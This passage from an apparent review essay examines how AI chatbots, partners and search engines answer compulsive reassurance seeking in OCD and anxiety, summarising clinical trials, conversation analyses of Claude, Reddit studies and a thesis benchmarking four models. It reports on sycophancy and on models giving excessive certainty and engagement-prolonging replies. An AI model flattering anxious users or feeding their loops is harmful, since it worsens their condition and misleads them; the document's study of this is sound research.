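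He would say the same words to her on the first call on Monday as on the fifth call on Thursday. In the original example, he snapped at her without warning, and she could wonder what his tone meant. A limit he announced before the worry began leaves her less to wonder about. He also doesn't have to decide again on every call, when tiredness would tempt him to give in.

The four features of this limit are not equally well supported. The evidence for consistency comes mainly from research on how intermittent rewards keep a habit going. The evidence for kindness comes from Neal and Radomsky's experiment and from the finding that patients with hostile relatives drop out of treatment more often. Announcing the limit and tying it to a goal are sensible parts of the treatments, but these trials didn't test them separately. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that their family contract may have contributed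 to the good results, but they had no comparison group that did everything except the contract.

The relatives in these trials were also unusually able to follow a plan. Mothers in the SPACE group had to attend every session, and Kobayashi and colleagues excluded six families because the relative couldn't fit in the appointments. A relative exhausted by years of questions may be the least likely to enrol. The treatments tested also included weekly support from a therapist. Lebowitz warned in Medical Xpress' *New way to combat childhood anxiety* (2019) that parents shouldn't ignore severe anxiety, which can do lasting damage if untreated.

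A parent also has authority that a partner lacks. The mother can decide what happens at bedtime, but the woman with the stove can phone her sister or drive home if her partner won't reassure her. In the Japanese trial, the patients took part in the joint sessions and helped write the contract. An adult who has agreed to a limit may keep to it even when other people would still reassure her, but a letter from her partner wouldn't necessarily get her to agree.

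## What changes when the listener is an AI assistant

When her partner stops answering, the woman with the stove can put the same question to a chatbot. It will answer right away and without impatience. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on which part of an answer feeds the next doubt, and on how the chatbot's answers compare with those she would have got elsewhere.

### Five properties of an answer

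Zaboski and colleagues treat therapeutic friction as a property of a patient's surroundings. It determines whether the woman has to hold back from phoning, which is an action, or tolerate doubt, which is a skill she may be good or bad at.

In their account, the amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how many times the person can ask before the source refuses. Three possible sources of an answer about the stove compare roughly as follows.

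| Property | Partner | Search engine | AI assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Seconds if he picks up, hours if he is in a meeting | Seconds, plus the time it takes to read the pages | Seconds, at any hour |
| Certainty | High if he has just looked, lower if he sounds unsure | Mixed, because pages disagree | Often high, though some models hedge more than others |
| Fit | He can check her actual stove | General advice about stoves | A reply to whatever details she types in |
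| Cost | His time and patience, her embarrassment | Almost none | Almost none |
| Repeats | Anything from one answer to years of them | No limit, but the same search finds much the same pages | Usually no limit, with new wording each time |

The assistant doesn't have the advantage in every row. Zaboski and colleagues argue that a relative's answer is limited by what the relative knows, whereas a chatbot draws on a vast amount of text and seldom hesitates. That fits a question such as "Am I a bad person?" But they also give the example "Is the door locked?", which a relative can answer better because he can go and look. A chatbot can only tell the woman that people who remember turning the knobs rarely leave the stove on. Assistants probably offer the most tempting answers about illness, morality and the distant future, where nobody at home can check.

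A partner's tiredness most affects the cost of asking and the number of repeats. If a patient hesitates to phone because her partner was short with her yesterday, asking has become harder even though he hasn't refused anything today. Yet Zaboski and colleagues leave cost out when they explain how to measure these properties. They would measure speed by the delay before a reply, certainty by how much the reply hedges, fit by asking raters to compare the reply with the feared outcome, and repeats by counting how often the patient returns to the same worry. A study that used only these measures could miss much of the effect of a partner's irritation.

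Some relatives give reassurance much as a chatbot does, such as the carers in the survey by Kobori and colleagues who gave it every hour. Zaboski and colleagues accept that a person who always answered instantly and with certainty would reduce friction in the same way as an AI system. A chatbot removes a limit for the woman whose partner snaps on the fifth call, but it may change little besides the source of the answers for a patient whose mother answers all day.

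### Three ways an assistant could interfere with treatment

Zaboski and colleagues propose three ways AI might undermine exposure and response prevention (ERP). One is that AI offers an exaggerated form of reassurance. Herring gull chicks peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. Biologists call this kind of exaggerated imitation a supernormal stimulus.

A chatbot's answer might seem more certain and better fitted to the question than it is. Suppose the woman types that she turned the knobs but was in a hurry, and gets a reply about people in a hurry. She adds that one knob is loose, and gets a reply about loose knobs. Her partner would have said "it's off" each time, but she can rephrase her question to the chatbot or regenerate its answer until it matches her doubt exactly.

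The next route is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies tune their models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Zaboski and colleagues cite research that found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested. They imagine a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model might accept the premise, treat some remote possibilities as serious, and then reassure him. The patient would then have more reason to think door handles are dangerous, when treatment is meant to let him learn that they aren't.

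An answer that exaggerates certainty flatly assures the patient that he is safe, while one that goes along with his fear leaves him partly in doubt. A long conversation could contain both kinds of answer, but they would probably need different remedies. Making a model hedge more would reduce false certainty but might give an anxious reader additional remote possibilities to worry about.

The third route is digital accommodation, in which the assistant takes over from a relative who answers ritual questions. A therapist can invite a relative to a session, explain the disorder and agree on a plan, as therapists did with the mothers in the SPACE trial. A general-purpose chatbot can't take part in treatment this way, although some products let users give the chatbot standing instructions.

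The therapist may not know about the chatbot. Zaboski and colleagues point out that standard intake questionnaires don't ask about AI use, and that patients may not mention it because they are ashamed or because everyone uses ChatGPT. If the woman leaves home as her treatment plan requires and then checks with a chatbot on the bus, her therapist will see only that the exposures aren't working. Hidden chatbot use could also make a good treatment look ineffective in a clinical trial.

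### Results that would refute the theory

Zaboski and colleagues derive six predictions from these routes and say what result would count against each. One is that the harm comes from the properties of an answer, regardless of who or what gives it. To test this, they propose an experiment that delivers all answers through a single channel and varies whether they are hedged or unhedged, generic or tailored, immediate or delayed, and limited or unlimited in number, which makes 16 combinations. The results would count against the theory if changing the properties made no difference, or if the source still mattered when the properties were equal.

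Rachman's theory of compulsive checking gives a reason to think the source of reassurance matters. A partner who says the stove is off takes on some of the blame if he is wrong, but a chatbot that has never seen the kitchen can hardly do so. If people with OCD often ask in order to share responsibility, as the interviews by Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest, a chatbot's answer should relieve them less than the same words from a partner. People might still come to feel they can hand responsibility to a machine. To settle this, researchers would need an experiment in which a chatbot gives some of the answers and a person gives the others.

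Another prediction is that reducing AI reassurance helps patients about as much as reducing accommodation by relatives. To test this, Zaboski and colleagues propose a randomised trial among patients who often seek reassurance from AI. One group would get ERP, and the other would get ERP plus practice in not consulting the AI. If the second group did no better, that would count against the prediction.

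If the extra practice failed to help, the result would be hard to interpret. A competent therapist who learned about the chatbot would tell the patient to stop using it for reassurance anyway, so the two groups might get nearly the same treatment. In some of the family trials, larger cuts in accommodation didn't bring larger improvements in symptoms, so AI reassurance might work the same way as a relative's, with neither mattering as much as clinicians think.

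### Relief that makes people harder to satisfy

Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who treats people with OCD at Stanford, developed another model with his colleague Golden. He explained the thinking behind it to Hepburn in a podcast interview, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* He says a chatbot relieves a patient's anxiety immediately, so she never has to wait for it to pass, and when the doubt returns, only the same immediate reassurance will calm it.

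Zaboski and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the patient fails to learn. Aboujaoude adds that she may become harder to satisfy. If he is right, the woman should find her partner's answers less calming after a few weeks of asking a chatbot, because the partner replies more slowly and says less. Researchers could check this by asking people to rate how much relatives' answers relieve them, before and after they start using an assistant heavily. Aboujaoude was describing what he had noticed among his patients over the previous six to ten months, and he didn't cite measurements.

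Aboujaoude's model also covers perfectionism. One of his patients used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip, looking for the best route, departure time, connection and price. With chatbots, it takes him ten to twelve hours. Aboujaoude thinks a partner, colleague or travel agent would not have gone along with this for so long. Each reply can contain a slightly better itinerary, so the man isn't repeating the same question, and a system that only looked for repeated questions might miss the problem. But a tool that makes it easy to compare hundreds of routes would tempt a perfectionist even without conversation.

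Aboujaoude also explains friction with the example of a stove. If someone asks a partner three or four times whether the stove is off, he says, the partner will eventually stop answering. The surveys of carers suggest that this is optimistic. But he also says that asking becomes awkward and embarrassing for the asker, which can happen even if the partner stays patient. If embarrassment limits the questions, a chatbot could remove that limit even in families where nobody refuses to answer.

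### Reassurance loops in Claude conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often these conversations might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over judgements and decisions that they would rather make themselves. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other Claude models rate the conversations, sort similar ones into clusters, and write a summary of each cluster.

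In a cluster titled "Compulsive Reassurance-Seeking Loops", users asked variations of the same question in conversations of 10 to more than 200 exchanges, although the answers stayed consistent. They worried about their health, relationships, morals, religion or studies. They wrote things like "just one more question" and carried on after promising to stop. Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance or that the pattern resembled OCD, and many users agreed but kept asking.

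Sharma and colleagues don't say how many conversations the cluster contains. It is one of 70 clusters that they made from 3,850 conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. They also describe three related clusters:

- People with health anxiety moved from one worry to the next for 5 to more than 80 exchanges, often while under a doctor's care.
- People who consulted Claude about every symptom did so for 50 to more than 200 exchanges, frequently asking whether they could eat something or take a medicine. They often put off seeing a professional.
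- People used Claude to manage anxiety for 50 to more than 200 exchanges, with questions such as "will I be okay?" and "does he care?"

In these summaries, Claude often recognised what was going on, at least well enough to say so, which partly contradicts the idea that a chatbot can't. It seems to have behaved like the carers who reminded the person that reassurance feeds OCD and then gave it anyway. If so, these users lacked a listener who acted on the observation.

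Telling users about the pattern may still work. The cluster consists of people who kept asking, so it can't show what share of users stopped. Someone who stopped as soon as Claude pointed out the pattern would have had a short conversation, which the researchers' system might not have flagged as a loop.

The study also can't link conversations by the same person. If the woman opened a new chat for each of her fifty questions, she would look like fifty people who each asked once about a stove. The true number of loops could be much higher than single conversations suggest. Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries didn't always match the conversations, so details such as how often Claude pointed out the pattern are approximate.

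Many of these users had other people to turn to. In the cluster about managing anxiety, most mentioned therapists, friends or partners. Across all conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users had some human support but with gaps, and about a quarter no longer had any that functioned. For that quarter, the assistant may not have replaced anybody. For the rest, it is unclear whether Claude was answering questions that their friends and relatives had grown tired of, or questions they had never asked anyone.

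Sharma and colleagues also searched a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for replies that might distort a user's beliefs or take over a personal decision. Users gave conversations with such replies a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trained a model directly on these ratings might make it more sycophantic. But when the researchers used 360 artificial prompts to test a scoring model of the kind used in training, it showed no strong preference for or against such replies. They didn't report how users rated the reassurance loops.

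### What people say about their own use

In 31 of the 100 Reddit posts that Barkhuff analysed, people with OCD described compulsions that involved AI. They asked it for reassurance, confessed to it, or had it make decisions for them. Someone who confesses to a chatbot is usually hoping to hear that what they did was acceptable, so confession is often reassurance seeking too.

Many posters knew what they were doing and used the clinical terms for it. One asked how to stop using AI for reassurance because they couldn't take it any more. Another had become more anxious since starting and wondered whether ChatGPT was the reason. But one poster, who expected to be downvoted, said AI reassurance always ended the spiral. That could be true for this person, or they could be describing the short-term relief that most people with OCD report after any reassurance.

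Some posters later became afraid of the conversations themselves. One had found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT, then realised that the confessions weren't private and panicked on finding that there was no way to delete them. Talking to a partner normally leaves no transcript. People can also reread a written record, which might help someone who can't remember the answer, or might become one more thing to check.

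Working alone, Barkhuff coded the first 100 suitable posts in the forum's search results, sorted by relevance. People who use AI without any trouble have little reason to write about it on a forum for OCD. The posts show that these experiences occur, but not how common they are.

Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a patient she calls Hailey, who was in her mid-20s and had generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey started using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss suggested it for emails to customers. Over the next two years, she began asking it whether her messages sounded aggressive, what a boyfriend meant by a text, and whether she would get into graduate school. She used it several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go days without it when things were calmer.

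Hailey knew that chatbots tend to please their users, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. It sometimes began by warning her that the answer would be hard to read, which made the answer more convincing to her. Sounding frank may only make an assistant's reassurance more powerful. Hailey still kept asking, "Are you just saying that?" In Coyne's theory, depressed people have the same doubt about their friends, and it seems that people can have it about a machine too.

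Armstrong thinks Hailey's friends and family would have seen that all this reassurance was making her more anxious, or would at least have grown tired of it. ChatGPT gave her no such stopping point. But Hailey eventually told her therapist, without being asked, that she was worried about becoming dependent. She had noticed that she no longer trusted herself to write, although she had written essays easily at university. She already had a therapist and raised the problem without anyone losing patience, so the exasperation that Saini and Bailen credit with sending people to therapy isn't always necessary.

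Armstrong acknowledges that one case can't establish that ChatGPT caused the loss of confidence. Hailey had doubted her judgement and sought reassurance from other people long before she used AI. Applying to graduate school and going through a breakup would have made her more anxious in any case.

*Can I Trust My Body?* gives a better idea of how AI and human support can exist side by side. The author, who has panic disorder, identified 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms over three years and had used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Some replies prompted him to check his body further. Over that period, he became less likely to call friends or relatives during an attack, but he still relied on them and on professional care at other times. He may have called less often because he was coping better, because he was using ChatGPT instead, or for both reasons.

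### Search engines never got tired either

Even if all of this is true, AI assistants may not have changed much. A 2022 study by Parsons and Alden, from before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, found that people may seek reassurance online as much as from one another. Karr, who summarises their work, lists many ways to seek reassurance without conversation, such as looking up symptoms, checking a relative's location on a phone, or studying a partner's Instagram for signs of fading love.

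Online forums have human listeners, and any one of them may lose patience, but there are so many that somebody else is usually awake and willing to answer. Barkhuff cites a 2025 analysis of an OCD forum in which many posts and comments involved reassurance seeking, even though the community was supportive.

A chatbot could even be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have turned to search engines and forums. Research reviewed in *Can I Trust My Body?* suggests that online searches can lead people from looking up common symptoms to reading about serious diseases, and that people who search more are also more distressed. Karr cites a study that links excessive online reassurance seeking to having too much information. A chatbot that calmly gives one sensible answer might spare someone with a headache hours of reading about brain tumours.

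The main reply to this objection is that a chatbot's answers fit the user's situation more closely. One of Barkhuff's posters said that Google gives reassurance too, but doesn't get into the specifics as ChatGPT does. A search for "stove left on" finds pages written for everybody, and the woman has to decide whether they apply to her loose knob, so she may still be in doubt afterwards. The chatbot's answer is about her knob, and she can object to it and get another answer.

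Doubt that remains after a search isn't necessarily good for her, though. In ERP, she stays uncertain long enough to find out that the kitchen doesn't burn down. If she spends that time reading about house fires, she may be just as uncertain and more frightened. So a search engine could leave her with more doubt than a chatbot does and still be worse for her. None of the studies here compared the two directly.

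People who seek reassurance from an AI assistant may also differ from those who ask another person. In a 2025 study by Parsons and colleagues, which Karr also summarises, people tended to ask other people for reassurance when they wanted emotional support, and to go online when they felt ashamed or feared being judged. People with OCD reported shame more often. Someone with an intrusive thought about harming a child may never have dared to tell a relative, so no relative could have grown tired of the question. For that person, an assistant would mostly replace a search engine.

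An AI assistant offers privacy and warm, conversational replies, so it may attract both people who used to search online in secret and people who used to phone a friend for comfort. The second group would lose whatever protection the friend's limits gave them. This is a guess based on a study of people's motives, and testing it would require asking new chatbot users where they used to take their worries.

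Searching the web is also becoming more like using a chatbot. One of Barkhuff's posters described how the AI answer that appears automatically with search results drew them into a new obsession, and how they then asked for reassurance about it. For this person, avoiding chatbots would no longer be enough to avoid AI reassurance.

### Whether AI reassurance makes people worse

When Zaboski and colleagues published their framework in September 2026, no study had tested whether AI reassurance weakens the learning that ERP depends on, so their argument rests on the similarity between a chatbot's answers and a relative's. That is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence that a relative's answers worsen symptoms is less clear than clinicians often assume.

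Cause and effect are as hard to separate here as they were with families. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety or depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The Norwegian study of anxious teenagers tentatively suggested a similar pattern, with anxiety leading to parents' accommodation more than the reverse. If the Chinese result holds more widely, heavy chatbot use would be more a sign of distress than a cause of it. But dependence on AI is a broad measure that could include homework, and an average across all adolescents could hide harm to the few who use AI for reassurance.

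The same review cites a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more anxious and depressed, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less so. This fits the view of Zaboski and colleagues that the purpose of AI use should predict treatment outcomes better than hours of use do. The same pattern would also appear if unhappy people look for comfort and contented people look for information.

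An experiment would be easier to run with chatbots than with families. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that always answers or to one that declines after the third repeat. They could also vary whether it declines kindly or curtly, and count all later requests for reassurance. The results would show how chatbots affect people who seek reassurance and provide some of the first causal evidence on whether a listener's limits protect anyone.

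## When tireless patience helps

When a listener gets tired, people hold back useful questions as well as compulsive ones. If the woman's partner snaps at her about the stove on Monday, she may not phone him on Tuesday, when she gets bad news from her doctor and needs to talk. A listener who never tires would have been better for her on Tuesday. Many people who confide in AI assistants describe similar needs.

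### Burden, shame and waiting

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, analysed 177 posts and 9,924 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. All date from the chatbot's first year and concern conversations about mental health. One user wrote that ChatGPT "never gets exhausted, never gets fed up with listening." Many users didn't want to overburden friends and relatives who had already heard about their troubles again and again. One kept returning to small annoyances that friends would have laughed at. Another, after a frustrating therapy session, wanted to talk without having to think about anyone else's feelings.

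Someone confiding in a tired friend has to watch for signs of impatience, apologise, and guess how much more they can ask. With a chatbot, they can give all their attention to the problem.

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 adults in the UK for about an hour each. All reported a diagnosed mental health condition and used AI for support. One woman, who faced a wait of at least four months for professional help, could open ChatGPT at two in the morning and get a reply. Another was desperate but didn't want to lean on her friends. A man found sexual anxiety hard to discuss even with a doctor, but could raise it with Microsoft's Copilot.

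Only one participant, a 23-year-old man, reported having OCD. He talked to ChatGPT every day while supporting his father through a cancer diagnosis, because he didn't want to add his own worries to his father's. He asked how he could stop worrying, which is support seeking. But he also liked lists of reasons not to stress, which could easily serve as reassurance. The interviews don't show whether he came to need that reassurance.

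Participants in both studies saw drawbacks too. Most of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed thought AI was fine for everyday distress, but many would want to talk to a human if they were in a crisis. One interviewee said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral. Some Reddit users worried that ChatGPT agreed with them too readily. One, whose most helpful therapy sessions had been emotionally exhausting, suspected that its responses were just what they wanted to hear.

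These studies are good evidence of why people turn to a tireless listener, but neither measured whether anyone got better. They also drew on people who had chosen to use AI this way or to discuss it online, so they probably missed many who tried it once and gave up.

### What people with OCD want from AI

People with OCD seem less interested in a patient listener. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews from 2024 with 24 American adults who said they had OCD. The interviews were about health technology in general and included only one planned question about AI, though participants also brought it up themselves.

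Most participants wanted AI to assist a clinician rather than replace one. One suggested it could write scripts for ERP exercises, and another wanted phone software that would learn their habits and notice when they were becoming manic. Many worried about errors and privacy. One thought people might be uncomfortable telling a chatbot intimate things, but many people in the other two studies found this easier than telling a person.

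Participants preferred humans for reassurance. One found it very reassuring, during a flare-up, to hear from an expert that his symptoms didn't mean he was insane. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that reassurance seeking is a feature of OCD and may have shaped these preferences. What patients value most in a therapist may therefore include answers that an ERP therapist would try to withhold.

### Questions that come back because the answer is gone

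A person with dementia may ask what day it is for the eighth time because they have forgotten the first seven answers. Refusing to answer is unlikely to teach them anything, since they may not remember asking. One post quoted in *Caregivers' Experience of Caring for a Family Member with Alzheimer's Disease* reads, "She's asked me 8 times within 30 min." In *Exploration of verbal repetition in people with dementia*, just under half of an online sample had such repetition tracked as a symptom, and earlier studies found it in 31% to 90% of people, depending partly on how they defined it.

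Even a simple device can help. In *Daily time management in dementia*, Persson, Dahlberg and colleagues (2023) interviewed six people with dementia and nine relatives in Sweden, three months after an occupational therapist had prescribed a device for keeping track of time. Most of the devices were electronic calendars that showed the date, the time, and whether it was morning or evening. Both groups said there were fewer questions about time, and the people with dementia felt more secure. But the simple calendars didn't show what was going to happen that day, so people with dementia still had to ask. One man said he might ask his wife thirteen times if something was particularly troublesome.

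The people with dementia had also been holding questions back to spare their relatives. One described giving up for a while, hoping the matter would sort itself out, and then having to ask anyway. Yet one relative said the questions made no difference to them. People may therefore stay silent to protect a listener who isn't tired. Persson and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't count the questions, so the size of the change is unknown.

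The evidence on talking devices is more limited. *You have interrupted me again!*, a paper on voice assistants for people with dementia, cites earlier work in which carers found it helpful that a prototype would recite the weather forecast 15 times in a row. The evidence from *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* is only a carer's expectation that robots could similarly help people who "ask the same question 100 times".

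In *A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia*, Yuan, Sadovnik and colleagues (2021) designed a robot that repeats the answer and also asks follow-up questions. A learning algorithm adjusts the frequency and difficulty of these questions to suit the person's abilities and engagement. The algorithm helped the robot choose what to do, but only in a simulation without patients.

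Studies with real patients have mostly been small and about other kinds of conversation. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, describes a pilot in which 19 people with Alzheimer's disease talked with a robot. They generally liked it, but the conversations were shorter and had more misunderstandings than those with humans. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), participants in diagnostic interviews valued the AI interviewer's patience and the lack of time pressure. But its thorough questioning sometimes made the interviews too long, which a tired human interviewer would probably have noticed.

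Carers may benefit as well. Salai, Kirton and colleagues (2022) report in *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* that one carer could work in the kitchen without worrying, because Alexa would announce if the man she cared for opened the front door. Participants said the technology didn't replace their own care. A device that answered most questions about the date could leave a daughter with more patience for the rest of her mother's conversation. Relatives of people with OCD are often worn out too, but a device that took over answering the ritual questions would relieve the relatives without leading the person to ask less.

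Learners also need repetition, and may be too embarrassed to ask for it. The young man with OCD in Purohit and Heuer's study asked ChatGPT "explain like I'm five" questions because nobody would make him feel ashamed. A therapist on Reddit described a severely depressed student who couldn't begin his thesis until ChatGPT broke the work into steps. These anecdotes suggest that people ask more freely when they don't expect to be judged. To find out whether they learn more, researchers would need to test what they can do afterwards without the chatbot.

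### Three years of panic attacks

*Can I Trust My Body?* recounts its author's experience of both the benefits and the risks of a patient listener. He and his counsellor agreed that ChatGPT could serve as a "medically knowledgeable friend". He had previously looked up his symptoms with search engines, and with ChatGPT he felt less caught in a cycle of reading about illnesses and becoming more anxious. He also wanted to spare his friends and family. They had assured him that he could always count on them, but one admitted to sometimes sleeping poorly for days from worrying about him.

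The clearest case of lasting help came after an attack in which his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that fast breathing lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling and numbness. He learned to recognise the sensation and doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. Breathing into a paper bag also came up in that conversation, although it conflicts with current first-aid guidance.

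He searched 87 conversations for replies about panic and related symptoms, and found 792. He could assign a main role to 636 of them.

| Main role of the reply | Example | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a symptom | Fast breathing can make the hands go numb | 207 |
| Checking for danger | Asking about warning signs | 155 |
| Reassuring | One raised blood-pressure reading isn't in itself an emergency | 114 |
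| Interrupting the checking | Asking him to stop measuring | 97 |
| Suggesting something to do | Sit down and breathe out slowly | 63 |

ChatGPT did try to interrupt his checking in about 15% of the classified replies. In one episode, he reported a blood pressure of 150/90, then a reading of nearly 160, and half an hour later said that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT responded to the word "finally" by saying that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe. He then said he had measured more than 30 times in that half hour. ChatGPT asked him to stop, but the records don't show whether he did.

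Sometimes ChatGPT's help led him to check more. In January 2026 he was worried about his blood pressure after starting a new medication. ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring it if his readings stayed within a certain range for 48 to 72 hours and he had no warning symptoms. He then asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria. During an earlier attack, he had taken a prescribed sedative and ChatGPT had listed its serious side effects, which gave him new symptoms to watch for when his original fear had begun to ease.

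His friends and family instead talked about other things and encouraged him to take off the watch he was using to check his heart rate. They could do this because they had seen him check, whereas ChatGPT had only what he typed.

Over the three years, his full panic attacks became much less frequent, although milder symptoms continued. The available evidence doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused this improvement, because he also had medication, monthly counselling and a psychiatrist. He selected, coded and translated the records alone. He also had more medical knowledge and better access to care than many people. A psychiatrist he consulted warned that anyone recommending this kind of support to others would first have to consider their age and existing illnesses, especially heart disease. Someone with chest pain might accept reassurance when they need a doctor.

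### A therapy chatbot compared with a waiting list

Controlled trials can show more than personal accounts about whether a chatbot helps. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot trained on dialogues prepared by experts. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

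Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale where a drop of five points is clinically meaningful. Four weeks later, scores were down 7.9 and 4.2 points from the start of the trial. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations after four weeks. The confidence intervals for both results were wide, from roughly 0.3 or 0.4 to 1.3 or 1.4.

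The waiting list shows how much people improve without the chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the group offered Therabot, which was 3.5 points more than on the waiting list. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, it's reasonable to attribute most of that difference to the offer of Therabot.

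But the comparison can't show what helped the Therabot group. They got therapy exercises, daily prompts and a reason to expect improvement, and they knew which group they were in when they rated their symptoms. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help. The results apply to a supervised chatbot, because staff reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response.

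Heinz and colleagues think unrestricted access was one reason for Therabot's success. The trial couldn't test this because it had no comparison group using Therabot with a daily limit. It also didn't recruit people for having OCD, so it offers little evidence on whether constant access is safe for someone who seeks reassurance compulsively. It does show that people with other conditions can improve while having constant access, at least over eight weeks.

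### How the person knows when to stop

Zaboski and colleagues agree that availability and patience aren't harmful in themselves. They suggest distinguishing useful help from reassurance by asking patients how they knew when to stop. Useful help ends when a task is finished, while reassurance ends when the person reaches an internal state, such as feeling certain.

Suppose the woman's therapist asks her to plan a week of leaving home without phoning her partner. If she asks a chatbot for help, gets a plan for each morning, and closes the chat, she has finished the task. But if she has the plan rewritten nine times because Thursday still doesn't feel right, she has turned her treatment homework into a ritual. The number of messages alone wouldn't show this, since a complicated plan might reasonably take nine drafts.

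Zaboski and colleagues propose three further signs of useful help:

- It leaves the feared outcome untested and the doubt in place. A chatbot can help the woman plan to leave the house without telling her that the stove is off.
- The person gradually learns to manage without the chatbot.
- It carries out a plan that the patient and therapist have agreed on. Asking a chatbot whether the exposure is a good idea amounts to seeking a second opinion.

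They consider the stopping rule especially important, and would worry about a patient who failed it even if the other signs were good. Nobody has yet shown that clinicians can reliably sort cases by these signs.

The stopping rule also has difficult cases. A student may stop asking about mortgages when the explanation "clicks", which is a feeling too, but a teacher could check the student's understanding by asking them to calculate a payment. Someone who is lonely at two in the morning may talk until they feel calmer, which is also an internal state, but they are looking for comfort rather than certainty. The rule therefore works best when the person is asking for information or assurance that something is safe.

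In dementia, forgetting and doubt can occur together. Some of the people Persson and colleagues interviewed repeated questions because they had forgotten the answers, while others wanted to check that they had understood. A calendar might answer the first kind of question, but people also wanted a relative to confirm what it said.

A compulsion can also look like a task. The man with the blood-pressure monitor kept measuring until he saw a number that made him feel safe. He could have said that he was finished when the reading came down to a normal level, which sounds like an objective endpoint. If his doctor had asked for two readings a day, he would have been finished after the second, whatever the result.

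## How AI models answer requests for reassurance

A chatbot's reply can help someone stop seeking reassurance or give them a reason to keep asking. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, points out that existing tests of chatbots measure qualities such as empathy, sycophancy and companionship, and that a warm reply can still give an anxious person the certainty that keeps them seeking reassurance. Wang's study, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, appears to be the first test designed around reassurance seeking.

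### Four models and 360 Reddit posts

Wang searched Reddit communities about anxiety, OCD, relationships and careers for phrases such as "please reassure me" and "my doctor said but", and found about 1,900 posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 959 of them as reassurance seeking. To qualify, a post had to describe a perceived threat and show at least one further sign, such as demanding certainty or asking again despite earlier answers. Three people classified 100 of the posts by the same rules, and they agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as they agreed with each other.

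Wang chose 360 of these posts, split equally among health and safety, decisions, and relationships or self-worth, and sent each one as a single message to four models. Two are commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two are models that anyone can download, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. GPT-5.4 scored all 1,440 replies for eight behaviours, four that may feed the loop and four that may interrupt it. The table gives the share of each model's replies that showed each behaviour.

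| Behaviour | Likely effect | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive certainty, such as "You are definitely fine" | Feeds | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Telling the user what to conclude or do | Feeds | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeping the user engaged, for example by offering more analysis | Feeds | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Treating the feared belief as reasonable or likely | Feeds | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
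| Admitting uncertainty or limits | Interrupts | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Helping the user reason or decide alone | Interrupts | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Naming the pattern of reassurance seeking or checking | Interrupts | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Turning to ways of coping with the anxiety | Interrupts | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

Every model expressed too much certainty in most of its replies. Qwen and Gemma did so almost every time, often in categorical terms, but they rarely offered to continue. GPT-5.4 and Claude were more careful about certainty and usually kept the conversation open. Claude was the most likely to point out the pattern, though it did so in fewer than four in ten replies. It was the only model that differed significantly from the rest on this behaviour.

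Which model did best depends on how much each behaviour matters. GPT-5.4's replies contained an average of 2.7 of the four behaviours that may feed the reassurance loop, compared with 2.5 for Qwen, 2.3 for Claude and 2.2 for Gemma. Gemma does best when the behaviours are counted equally because it almost never offered to keep talking, although it was excessively certain in nearly every reply. It is not known whether offering more analysis harms an anxious person as much as a confident answer does.

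The models' answers also varied with the subject of the post. The models were most likely to admit limits and suggest ways of coping when the fear was about health or safety, to tell users what to do when the post was about a decision, and to endorse a user's fears or guilt when the post was about relationships or self-worth.

### One reply, five labels

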